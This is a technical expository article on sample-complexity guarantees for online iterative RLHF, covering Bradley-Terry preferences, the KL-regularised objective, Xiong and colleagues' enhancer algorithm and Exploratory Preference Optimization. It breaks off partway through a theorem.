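# Sample-complexity guarantees for online iterative RLHF and the assumptions behind them

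## Preference learning in rounds as a mathematical problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements about their answers. Developers can rarely write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. RLHF converts many such comparisons into a numerical score, the reward, and then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the method's fame to the release of ChatGPT and treats it as one part of post-training, the sequence of steps that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

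In online iterative RLHF, judging and training alternate. The current model answers a batch of prompts, a judge compares the answers, and training on the comparisons produces a new model, whose answers are judged in the next round. Theoretical work proves how many comparisons this loop needs before the model comes close to the best one attainable. The proofs use simplified descriptions of the model, the judge and the goal.

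### One round of the loop

In this setting, a language model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers. Training starts from a fixed model, the reference policy, which developers have usually fine-tuned on example conversations. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes training as T rounds with m comparisons in each.

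1. A batch of m prompts arrives, each a random draw from a fixed distribution.
2. For each prompt the learner (the training algorithm) samples two answers, using policies that it has computed from all earlier data.
3. A judge looks at each pair and picks the better answer. The label is a single bit.
4. The learner adds the labelled pairs to its data and refits a reward model, which gives a number to every combination of prompt and answer.
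5. The learner computes a new policy that does well under the refitted reward model, and the next round begins.

Some algorithms merge the last two steps. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best known of them, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Depending on the algorithm, both answers may come from the newest policy, or one may come from an older or deliberately different policy.

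Many laboratories collect all their comparisons once, at the start. Anthropic made an early case for collecting more during training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated both reward models and policies about once a week. Their reward models had become less reliable at high scores, and they attributed this to a lack of data there. The first comparisons came from weak models, whose answers seldom deserved a high score, but a policy trained to score well produces exactly the answers that the data lack. They therefore had crowdworkers compare answers from each new policy, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and retrained.

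To check that the gain did not come from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings on datasets of equal size. One dataset held about 44,000 comparisons from their early models. The other held about 15,000 of those, 15,000 on answers that an early reward model had selected from several candidates, and 15,000 on answers from the weekly refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This was one pair of training runs, on helpfulness alone, but it isolates the effect of the data well. They also found that RLHF tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, which limits what can be learned from the next round. This difficulty is also important in the theory. They partly countered it by deploying several snapshots of the model at once.

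Repeated rounds cost money and time, as the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs at least a dollar and sometimes more than ten, while a label from an AI judge costs less than a cent. According to Xiong and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 project began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) regard the amount of feedback that existing methods require as a major barrier to getting new abilities out of RLHF. These demands are why researchers want theorems that bound how many comparisons are needed.

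### What a comparison reveals

Counting comparisons requires a model of the judge. Most of the theory uses the Bradley-Terry model, named after a paper of 1952, though some results need only a win probability for each pair. Under Bradley-Terry, every answer to a given prompt has a hidden reward r, and the judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

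The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100%.

If A has reward 0.8 and B has reward 0.3, the difference is 0.5 and the judge picks A with probability σ(0.5), or about 0.62. Adding 10 to both rewards changes neither the difference nor the probability, so we cannot distinguish rewards of 0.8 and 0.3 from rewards of 10.8 and 10.3, however many comparisons we collect. The unknown offset can even vary from prompt to prompt, since the judge only compares answers to the same prompt. The offset doesn't affect the best way to divide probability among the answers to a prompt, because that depends on the same differences.

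The learner usually refits the reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. This means minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all labelled pairs. If the reward model places A half a point above B, the loss for that pair is 0.47 when the judge chose A and 0.97 when the judge chose B.

Xiong and colleagues, like several of their successors, assume rewards between 0 and 1. The largest possible difference is then 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so under this assumption the judge never prefers one answer to another more than 73% of the time. A more decisive judge requires a wider range, which makes the rewards harder to estimate. The judge picks A 99.3% of the time at a difference of 5 and 99.8% of the time at a difference of 6. Telling those two cases apart with 95% confidence takes more than two thousand labels, compared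 with a few dozen for differences of 0 and 1.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) express this in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* with a constant κ, the largest value of 1/σ′ over all possible comparisons, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. κ is about 5 if rewards differ by at most 1, about 150 if they differ by at most 5, and about 22,000 if they differ by at most 10. Factors like κ multiply many of the bounds and grow exponentially with the reward range.

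### The objective and its exact solution

A policy that maximised reward and nothing else would give every prompt its single highest-scoring answer, every time. Xiong and colleagues give two reasons not to want this. The highest-scoring answer under a reward for safety may always be a refusal. And a learned reward contains errors, which a pure maximiser exploits, for instance by repeating pleasing but irrelevant words. Practitioners therefore penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and the theory adopts the same objective:

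J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ reference).

The expectation is over prompts x and over answers a drawn from the policy π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over those same draws, of log(π(a|x) / reference(a|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. Because a whole answer counts as one action and nothing carries over from one prompt to the next, the problem is a KL-regularised contextual bandit. A bandit problem involves choosing repeatedly among options of unknown value, and here the prompt is the context.

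For a known reward this problem has an exact solution, the Gibbs policy:

π(a|x) = reference(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The derivation, which Lambert gives step by step, rests on one rearrangement. For each prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the Gibbs policy. Nothing in β log Z(x) depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the Gibbs policy is the unique maximum.

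Take again the two answers with rewards 0.8 and 0.3. The Gibbs formula multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.5/β), which is about 1.65 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 0.1. The result depends heavily on where the reference policy starts:

| Probability of A under the reference policy | Under the best policy, β = 1 | Under the best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 15% | 94% |
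| 1% | 1.6% | 60% |

With β = 1, the best policy stays near the starting policy even though A is plainly better, whereas with β = 0.1 it can make a rare answer the usual one.

The values follow the same pattern. In the 10% row, the reference policy has value 0.35, and the best achievable value is 0.363 at β = 1 and 0.576 at β = 0.1. A learner that collects no comparisons and keeps the reference policy therefore falls short by only 0.013 under the strong penalty (β = 1), but by 0.226 under the weak one (β = 0.1). Much of what the theorems can guarantee depends on whether the penalty is strong or weak. Whether a given β is a strong penalty depends on the scale of the rewards, since only the ratio r/β enters the Gibbs formula.

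Papers use different symbols for penalty strength. Here it is always β, as in Xie and colleagues, and a larger β means a stronger pull towards the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues write it as η and use β for an unrelated constant. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, and Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, use η for the reciprocal, 1/β, as do Zhao and colleagues in the papers that both build on. An η of 0.1 in Xiong and colleagues therefore describes the same penalty as an η of 10 in Wu and colleagues, and a factor of e^η in Wu and colleagues becomes e^(1/β) in the notation used here.

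### How the theorems count

The best policy, π*, is the Gibbs policy for the true reward. A policy π is ε-optimal if J(π*) − J(π) is at most ε. The sample complexity of a method is the number of labelled comparisons that suffices for it to find an ε-optimal policy. Because labels are random, any learner can fail to find one, so the theorems guarantee success with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ fixed in advance. Reducing δ usually increases the sample complexity by only a factor logarithmic in 1/δ.

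Regret is the sum, over all T rounds, of the gap J(π*) − J(π_t), where π_t is the policy used in round t. Because regret counts every round, a learner that uses poor policies while exploring but ends with an excellent one can have low sample complexity and high regret.

A regret bound nevertheless yields a sample complexity, by an argument that Xie and colleagues use. The best policy among the T rounds is at least as good as the average one, and the average gap is the regret divided by T. Picking out the best policy takes some extra validation data. With one comparison per round, regret of order √T gives an average gap of order 1/√T, so on the order of 1/ε² comparisons bring the gap below ε. If the regret is only of order log T, the average gap is of order (log T)/T, and about 1/ε comparisons suffice, up to a logarithmic factor.

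These rates differ widely. After 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and log T is about 9; after a million, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. Cutting the target gap ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies a 1/ε² sample requirement by 100 and a 1/ε requirement by 10. The 1/ε² rate is familiar from opinion polls, where estimating a 50% share to within one percentage point takes roughly 10,000 responses and estimating it ten times as precisely takes a million. In ordinary bandit problems, without a KL penalty, classical lower bounds show that no method can beat √T regret in the worst case. Wu and colleagues contrast these bounds with the log T and 1/ε rates that recent work has obtained with the penalty.

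The notation O(1/ε), however, leaves out constant factors, which can be enormous in this field. Wu and colleagues' regret bound, for example, contains the factor e^(1/β). A requirement of e^(1/β)/ε comparisons is smaller than one of 1/ε² only when ε is below e^(-1/β). That threshold is about 0.37 at β = 1 but 0.000045 at β = 0.1, a precision that nobody training a language model needs. Both requirements would be upper bounds, so a real loop may need far fewer comparisons.

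Two conditions recur in almost every result. The first, realizability, is that the truth lies among the candidates the learner considers. Wang and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to a known finite class of functions. Their bound depends only on the logarithm of the class's size, so the class can be very large. Li and colleagues, like Xiong and colleagues, assume that the true reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of d features that a fixed network computes from the prompt and answer. Xie and colleagues instead assume that the class of policies they search contains π*. The Gibbs formula links these versions because it gives the reward, up to the harmless offset, in terms of π* and the reference policy.

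Coverage describes how well the answers already collected represent those that a good policy would give. One common measure is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the good policy and its probability under the policy that produced the data. In the last row of the table, at β = 0.1, that ratio is 60 for answer A. If both answers in each pair come from the reference policy, only about 20 comparisons in 1,000 compare A with B, and the other 980 compare an answer with itself. Once the loop has reached the policy that gives A 60% of the time, the share of useful comparisons rises to 48%, or to about 60% if one answer comes from the new policy and the other from the reference policy. Real prompts have an enormous number of possible answers, and Xiong and colleagues argue that no fixed dataset can cover them all.

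The KL penalty limits how bad coverage can get. Wu and colleagues point out that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy can make an answer at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. This bound is about 2.7 at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, which is too large to be reassuring.

### From duelling bandits to the KL penalty

The mathematics is older than its application to language models. In 2012, Yue and colleagues studied duelling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed set, sees only which one wins, and tries to keep its regret low. Dudík and colleagues added a context in 2015, so that the better option could depend on the situation, and Saha gave a method with near-optimal regret for the contextual version in 2021. Christiano and colleagues popularised learning from comparisons in deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Theorists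 then took up preference-based reinforcement learning, where the judge compares whole sequences of actions. They first studied small finite worlds, and Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to large ones in 2022. Most of this work aimed to maximise reward, which a deterministic policy can do. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues instead studied the KL-regularised objective that laboratories optimise, whose best policy is random. They analysed it for fixed datasets, online rounds and mixtures of the two.

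Every step of this development kept a single function for the probability of each verdict, and that function does not depend on the round or the policy in use. Wang and colleagues state the condition explicitly: given the prompt and the two answers, the label does not depend on the past. Online rounds change which pairs the judge sees, and coverage conditions are meant to handle that change. The set-up does not allow the probability of a verdict on the same pair to change, whether because tastes drift over months or because of a performative effect, in which the deployed model itself alters how people judge. Both kinds of change have time to occur when developers consult the same judges week after week.

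## The first guarantee for the KL-regularised loop: Xiong and colleagues

In a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Xiong and colleagues proved a sample-complexity bound for the KL-regularised loop. Their algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy using d²/(γ²ε²) labelled comparisons, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The number of features that determine the reward is d, and γ measures how much a single label reveals, which is little when the judge is decisive. The bound holds without an initial dataset if the learner explores deliberately. A second theorem replaces exploration with good offline data.

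### A linear reward and a single judge

The true reward is linear, r(x, a) = θ* · φ(x, a), where the vector φ(x, a) holds the d features and has length at most 1. The learner knows φ but not the weight vector θ*, whose length is at most B, so learning the judge's preferences means estimating d numbers. In every round, the labels come from the Bradley-Terry model with the same θ*. Xiong and colleagues chose the linear form for clarity and note that the argument extends to richer classes of reward functions with a similar low-dimensional structure.

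The bound depends on the limit B through γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), the slope of the logistic function at a reward difference of B. This slope is about 0.2 at B = 1 and 0.007 at B = 5. It is the reciprocal of Li and colleagues' constant κ for differences of up to B.

B bounds the length of θ*, which can exceed the reward range when good and bad answers have similar features. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two answers differ in reward by 1 but their feature vectors are only 0.2 apart, θ* must have length at least 5.

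### The main policy and the enhancer

In each round the learner computes two policies, and each supplies one of the two answers to every prompt.

The first, the main policy, exploits what the learner already knows. The learner fits θ by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons so far and takes the Gibbs policy for the resulting reward, with no bonus for uncertainty. The second policy, the enhancer, is chosen to make the comparisons informative. The theorem covers only the main policy's performance, so the enhancer's answers can be worse without weakening the guarantee.

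To choose the enhancer, the learner needs a measure of what it doesn't know. Let z = φ(x, a¹) − φ(x, a²) be the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers in a comparison. The verdict depends on the answers only through z. The learner maintains a covariance matrix,

Σ = λI + the sum of z zᵀ over all past comparisons,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that keeps Σ invertible. The uncertainty of a new comparison is

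u(z) = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z).

Suppose there are only two features, length and politeness, and that λ = 1. The learner has labels for 99 comparisons between equally polite answers that differ by one unit in length. Another such comparison has uncertainty 1/√100, or 0.1. A comparison between answers that differ by one unit in politeness still has uncertainty 1, because none of the labelled pairs differed in politeness. The learner should therefore choose an enhancer whose answers are about as long as the main policy's but differ from them in politeness.

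An unrestricted search for uncertainty could lead far away from any good policy. Xiong and colleagues therefore give the enhancer a KL budget. A policy π′ is eligible only if

β · KL(π′ ‖ main policy) ≤ w · u(π′).

Here u(π′) is the uncertainty in the difference between the average features of π′ and the main policy, and w is the width of the confidence region around the estimated θ. The left side is the penalty for moving away from the main policy. The right side bounds the error in the estimated reward difference between the two policies. The learner picks the eligible policy with the greatest uncertainty.

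With high probability, the best policy π* is always eligible. The main policy is optimal for the estimated reward, under which π* scores lower by exactly β · KL(π* ‖ main policy). Under the true reward, π* is at least as good as the main policy. The estimated gap between the two policies must therefore be wrong by at least this KL term. That error is at most w · u(π*), so the KL term is too. As the uncertainty shrinks, the budget also brings the enhancer closer to π*, so its answers improve.

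After the last round, the learner uses a validation set to choose the best of all the main policies it has computed.

### Why the learner runs out of surprises

The proof depends on a limit to how often the learner can meet a comparison it is very uncertain about. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, used this argument before RLHF existed, for learners that observe rewards directly. Theorists call u(z) the elliptical potential because the vectors with uncertainty below a given level form an ellipsoid.

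The argument follows the determinant of Σ, a single number that grows as comparisons accumulate. Adding a comparison multiplies the determinant by exactly 1 + u(z)², so a comparison with uncertainty above 1 more than doubles it. The determinant starts at λ^d. If every difference vector has length at most 1, then after T comparisons it is at most (λ + T/d)^d. This leaves room for only so many doublings, and the number of comparisons with uncertainty above 1 is at most

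d · log(1 + T/(λd)) / log 2.

With d = 100 and λ = 1, at most 665 of the first 10,000 comparisons can be this surprising, and at most 1,328 of the first million. This limit grows like d log T, where T is the number of comparisons.

*Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) contains a sharper version, which applies the same reasoning only to the surprising comparisons. The number of surprising comparisons then appears on both sides of the inequality, and T drops out. In the example, the limit becomes about 258, however long the learning continues. Xiong and colleagues quote a similar lemma for any threshold. In the same example, their formula allows about 390 comparisons with uncertainty above 1 and about 140,000 with uncertainty above 0.1, so the guarantee is much weaker when every comparison must be nearly predictable.

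Low uncertainty helps only if the estimated reward fits the comparisons already seen. For any two weight vectors, the disagreement about a new comparison is at most u(z) times their combined disagreement about the past ones, which is the square root of the summed squares, with a small term for λ. A standard result on maximum likelihood shows that the combined disagreement between the estimate and θ* is at most of order √(d + log(1/δ))/γ, apart from the λ term, however many comparisons the learner has seen. The factor 1/γ appears because labels give information about differences in probability, which the learner has to convert into differences in reward. The result requires old and new labels to follow the same θ*.

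### From surprises to a number of comparisons

The proof of Theorem 3, the online guarantee, combines these facts. The gap in value between π* and the main policy is at most the estimation error times the uncertainty of the difference between the two policies. The learner can't compute this uncertainty because it doesn't know π*. But π* is eligible to be the enhancer, and the enhancer is the eligible policy whose difference from the main policy is most uncertain, so the uncertainty for π* is no greater than the uncertainty for the enhancer. Since every label compares the main policy with the enhancer, the enhancer's uncertainty can't stay high for long.

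The learner works in batches of m = d/(γ²ε²) comparisons. The batched version of Σ averages over each batch, so a whole round counts as one step in the determinant argument. Up to about d log T of the T rounds can be surprising. Xiong and colleagues set T just above d log T (about 650 rounds for d = 100), so at least one round has an uncertainty no larger than a constant. The large batches reduce the estimation error to about √(d/(γ²m)), which equals ε for this choice of m. The total number of comparisons, mT, is then d²/(γ²ε²) up to logarithms. One factor of d comes from estimating d weights and the other from the d directions in which the learner can be surprised.

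Without the constants and logarithms, the formula gives these values:

| Features d | Limit B | Target gap ε | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.6 × 10⁹ |
| 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ |

The figure in the first row is about 18 times the 1.4 million online comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2, and at a dollar each the labels would cost 26 million dollars. Using the actual 650 rounds restores one of the omitted logarithms and raises the figure to about 170 million comparisons. The last row uses roughly the width of the final layer in a seven-billion-parameter language model, a more realistic number of features than 100.

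These figures may be slightly too low. Two feature vectors of length 1 can lie 2 apart, so under a candidate reward function the rewards of two answers can differ by as much as 2B. A strict calculation would use the slope of the logistic function at 2B, which raises the first row to about 9 × 10⁷ and the third to almost 5 × 10¹⁴. All of these figures are upper bounds, however. The theorem's main achievement is to show that the requirement grows only polynomially in d and 1/ε, even though the number of possible answers is enormous.

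Theorem 3 guarantees a good main policy in at least one round, but not necessarily the last, so the algorithm ends with a validation step. Xiong and colleagues also prove a regret bound of order d√T/γ, up to logarithms, for a learner that updates after every comparison. This bound gives the same sample complexity, but the learner would have to compute a new policy millions of times. The bound also holds for the average regret of the main policy and the enhancer, because the KL budget limits how bad the enhancer can be. This matters when real users see both answers.

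The comparison count does not include the penalty strength β, although the theorem is about the penalised objective. The proof produces a helpful term, −β · KL(π* ‖ main policy), but Xiong and colleagues don't use it to reduce the count. This makes the count larger than necessary when the penalty is strong. With rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy falls short of the best policy by at most 1/(8β). When β is 1.25 or more, a learner can therefore reach ε = 0.1 by returning the reference policy without collecting any labels, while the formula still gives a count of tens of millions.

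### Offline data in place of exploration

Computing the enhancer is difficult, so Xiong and colleagues also analyse a simpler algorithm for developers who already have a dataset. In this hybrid setting the main policy works as before, but the second answer always comes from the reference policy. The learner does not try to explore, so the offline data must supply whatever the online comparisons miss.

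Xiong and colleagues show that offline data alone has clear limits. Even with infinitely many labels, DPO identifies the best policy only if the source of the data has some chance of producing every answer that policy can give. The loss does not constrain the trained policy on answers the source never produces. Their Theorem 1 handles finite datasets through pessimism, subtracting an uncertainty term from the estimated reward so that the learner avoids answers whose rewards are uncertain. One version of this method does no worse than the reference policy, however poor the data, and how much better it does depends on coverage.

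The coverage condition in Theorem 2, the hybrid guarantee, concerns a single direction in feature space, the one that leads from the average features of the reference policy's answers to those of the best policy's. If the best policy is more polite than the reference policy but no more verbose, the dataset must contain enough comparisons that differ in politeness. It need not contain any that differ in length. When the offline dataset is about as large as the planned online one, the condition amounts to

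uncertainty of this direction under the offline data ≤ C_cov / √(number of online comparisons).

The constant C_cov is small when coverage is good. Xiong and colleagues point to Llama 2 as evidence that datasets of similar size are realistic. In this case the hybrid algorithm needs about

(d² + d · C_cov²) / (γ²ε²)

comparisons. For d = 100, a C_cov of 10 doubles the online requirement of Theorem 3, and a C_cov of 100 multiplies it by 101. Developers can't check the condition beforehand, because it involves the features of the best policy, which they are trying to find. They have reason to worry about it, too. Xiong and colleagues note that the KL divergence between a trained policy and its starting point can exceed 25 in practice. At 25, an answer typical of the trained policy is about 7 × 10¹⁰ times as likely under that policy as under the starting one.

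Collecting online data can still help when the offline data already covers the right direction, because the full version of Theorem 2 measures coverage on both datasets together. As the main policy approaches the best one, comparisons between the main policy and the reference policy become the comparisons that the condition requires. Xiong and colleagues therefore expect coverage to improve during training, but they conservatively leave this improvement out of their final formula.

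### What the experiments tested

For their main experiment, Xiong and colleagues used the hybrid algorithm with the three-billion-parameter model Open-LLaMA-3B-V2. The prompts came from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. The labels came from a gold judge, UltraRM-13B, a frozen reward model that stands in for human raters. The penalty strength β was 0.1.

The offline methods trained on 77,000 comparisons between answers from a fine-tuned Open-LLaMA model. The hybrid learner started with 25,000 of these and could request 52,000 more labels during training, so the totals were equal. It ran for three rounds, and in the first it trained with DPO on the offline comparisons. In the second and third, the current model and the initial model each answered new prompts, the gold judge labelled the answers, and the learner trained with DPO on all the data collected so far. Training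 restarted from the initial model each round.

One competitor was ordinary DPO. Another was Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), which fits a reward model to the offline labels, generates many new answers and keeps a selection that resembles samples from the Gibbs policy. It then labels these answers with the fitted reward model and runs DPO on them. When β is small, RSO discards almost everything it generates. Xiong and colleagues calculate an acceptance rate of about 0.00004 for a typical reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1. They therefore added a competitor of their own, multi-step RSO, which lowers β in stages (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) so that each stage begins closer to its target. Neither form of RSO uses new labels from the gold judge.

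The table gives each model's average score from the gold judge on held-out HH-RLHF prompts and on prompts from a different dataset, UltraFeedback. The last column gives the share of HH-RLHF prompts on which the gold judge preferred the model's response to DPO's.

| Method | Reward, HH-RLHF | Reward, UltraFeedback | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 0.27 | −0.21 | – |
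| DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | – |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 54% |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 63% |
| Hybrid online algorithm | 2.67 | 2.46 | 67% |

The hybrid algorithm came first in every column, and each of its rounds achieved more reward than the previous one at the same KL divergence. But multi-step RSO, which used no online labels, beat DPO by 0.44 points, compared with 0.52 for the hybrid algorithm. Better use of the offline data could therefore provide most of the gain over DPO in this experiment.

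GPT-4, as a second judge on 100 HH-RLHF prompts, preferred the hybrid model to DPO 42 times, preferred DPO 13 times and declared 45 ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the hybrid model scores 65%, against 57% for multi-step RSO. With so few prompts, each score has a standard error of three to four percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On UltraFeedback prompts, the paper reports a GPT-4 score of 59% for the hybrid model, but the wins, losses and ties it lists are identical to those for RSO and give a score of 52%. One of the two entries is presumably an error.

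Answer length also complicates the results. The hybrid model's average answer length grew from 161 to 243 and then 263 over the three rounds. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain, since many preference models favour longer answers. It can't explain the whole gain, because RSO's answers were even longer, at 275, but scored lower.

They also trained Zephyr-SFT, a stronger model with seven billion parameters, for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. The trained model won 30.5% of the comparisons, or 24.2% after a correction for length. In the second round, its corrected score passed that of a version trained with offline DPO. A later version reached a corrected score of 34.8%, but it used a better reward model and improved prompts, so this figure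 does not measure the effect of the loop alone.

### The missing enhancer

Neither experiment used the enhancer of Theorem 3. For a neural network there is no formula for the uncertainty that the enhancer should maximise, and estimating it remains an open problem. The theory and the experiments differ in several other ways:

| In the theorems | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| Reward linear in d fixed features | Neural network trained throughout |
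| Exact Gibbs policy for the fitted reward | Approximation by DPO |
| Second answer from the enhancer, or from the reference policy given good coverage | Initial model (3B experiment) or best of eight samples (7B experiment) |
| More than d log T rounds, about 650 for d = 100 | Three rounds |

The smaller experiment follows the hybrid algorithm in taking its second answers from the initial model, but Xiong and colleagues did not estimate C_cov, so it is unknown whether the 25,000 offline pairs met the coverage condition. In the larger experiment, the model generated eight answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best. Xiong and colleagues show that choosing the best of n answers keeps the KL divergence from the original policy below log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8. This fits the idea of a KL budget, but it selects answers for high reward instead of high uncertainty.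 Other substitutes they mention from industry are checkpoints from different stages of training, as in Anthropic's work, and different sampling temperatures, as in Llama 2.

An overlapping team later published *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a practical recipe for online iterative RLHF. Wu and colleagues later obtained theoretical guarantees without an uncertainty bonus, partly because such bonuses usually take a lot of computation.

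In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider the exploration step of Xiong and colleagues an intractable optimisation problem, and they see a significant gap between the theorems and the heuristic variants tested in the experiments. They also object that this line of work takes the second answer from the reference policy. Once the main policy is clearly better, its answers win nearly every comparison, even when they are mediocre. The labels then give little information about which of its answers are best, which is a practical form of the problem behind γ.

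To test this, Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model by iterative DPO, taking the second answer either from the current policy or from the initial one. After three rounds, the current-policy variant beat the starting model on 91.2% of prompts and the initial-policy variant on 89.4%. They also report that the reward distribution kept shifting in the current-policy variant and almost stopped in the other. The third-round average rewards in their table contradict this description, and the two values appear to have been swapped.

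Their remedy is to periodically replace the source of the second answer with the best policy found so far, so that the main policy is always compared with a strong one. This produced the first sample-complexity bound that grows polynomially with the reward range R, as R⁷/ε², where earlier bounds grow exponentially. The bound is an improvement only when the range is wide. At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, while the factor 1/γ² at a reward difference of 5 is about 23,000. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, while 1/γ² at a reward difference of 10 is almost 500 million. The two theorems also rest on different assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that the probability of a verdict, rather than the reward, is linear in the features, and they let the KL penalty shrink towards zero as the number of comparisons grows.

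## When exploration must be deliberate: Exploratory Preference Optimization

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) adds one term to the DPO loss, which makes the newest policy itself explore. It needs neither a separate enhancer policy nor an estimate of uncertainty. Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the number of comparisons XPO needs, and the bound has no explicit factor exponential in 1/β. They also show that a learner needs some such term because it can take exponentially long to find a better answer if it only samples from its current policy.

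### How a learner can miss the better answer

Xie and colleagues' negative result, Proposition 2.1, concerns Online DPO. In each round, this algorithm draws two answers from the current policy, gets a label and refits the policy to all the labels so far. They call this passive exploration because new answers can come only from the policy's own randomness.

The counterexample has one prompt and two answers. Answer A has reward 1 and answer B has reward 1/2. The reference policy gives A with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is tiny when β is small. The learner only has to choose between the reference policy and the best policy.

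In the first round, both sampled answers are almost certainly B. Every policy has the same DPO loss when the two answers are identical, and the proof assumes that the learner keeps the reference policy when losses tie. Each later round therefore repeats the first until a draw produces A. There is a roughly 37% chance that A is not drawn in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, and in that case the learner's policy falls short of the best one by at least 1/8 throughout those rounds.

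| Penalty strength β | Probability of A under the reference policy | Rounds the learner can remain stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.000000001% | 36 billion |

At β = 0.01, the shortfall is actually about 0.375, three times the guaranteed 1/8.

The reference policy in this example changes with β. A policy that always answers A incurs a penalty of β times the logarithm of 1/(reference probability of A), which equals 1/8 in every row. A weaker penalty therefore makes rarer answers worth finding, and a passive learner takes longer to find them. The proposition concerns the worst reference policy. If the reference policy instead gave A 1% of the time at every β, Online DPO would first sample A after about 50 rounds on average.

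The same argument applies to offline DPO, whose data come from the reference policy, and to versions that collect labels in large batches.

With rewards of 1 and 1/2, the proposition covers only values of β below about 0.087, which excludes the 0.1 common in experiments. But the argument does not depend on the content of the labels, so multiplying both the rewards and β by ten leaves the learner stuck for just as long and makes the shortfall ten times as large. A β of 0.1 can therefore cause the same problem when rewards differ by 5.

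### One more term in the loss

DPO relies on the Gibbs formula, solved for the reward. Every policy π is the best policy for the reward β log(π(a|x)/reference(a|x)), plus an offset that cancels in every comparison. A policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, and DPO fits it to the labels by maximum likelihood. The loss for one labelled pair is

−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/reference(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/reference(rejected)] ).

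In each round, XPO draws one answer from the newest policy and the other from the reference policy. It then chooses the policy that minimises

sum of DPO losses over all labelled pairs + α · sum of log π(a|x) over all reference answers drawn so far.

The positive number α sets the weight of the new term. The algorithm minimises the whole expression, so it favours policies that give the reference policy's answers a low probability.

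This is a form of optimism, which means acting on the most favourable view of the rewards that the data still allow. If the view is correct, the learner does well, and if it is wrong, the next labels expose the error. The connection with probabilities again comes from the Gibbs formula. For the best policy, the value of a prompt equals

r(x, a) − β log(π(a|x)/reference(a|x)),

whichever answer a we insert. Suppose we insert a typical reference answer. The lower its probability under π, the higher the value that π implies for the prompt. It only makes sense to abandon the familiar answers if something much better exists.

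In the two-answer example with β = 0.01, the new term solves the problem almost at once. After the first comparison of B with itself, the two policies tie on the DPO loss. B's log-probability is about 0 under the reference policy and −37.5 under the best policy, so any positive α makes XPO switch to the best policy. XPO then compares A with B, and the judge prefers A 62% of the time. The average DPO loss on these comparisons is 0.663 for the best policy and 0.693 for the reference policy, so the DPO loss now also favors the best policy.

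If A had been worse than B by 0.5, the optimistic policy's average loss would have been 0.785. The learner would then have returned to the reference policy, as long as α was below about 0.0025. With a larger α, the bonus would have outweighed the evidence from the labels. The theorem makes α proportional to β/√T, so the bonus is weaker in longer runs.

### The sample-complexity guarantee

Theorem 3.1 applies to the best of the policies that XPO produces over T rounds, which the learner can identify with validation data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap J(π*) − J(π) for this policy is at most

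(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ),

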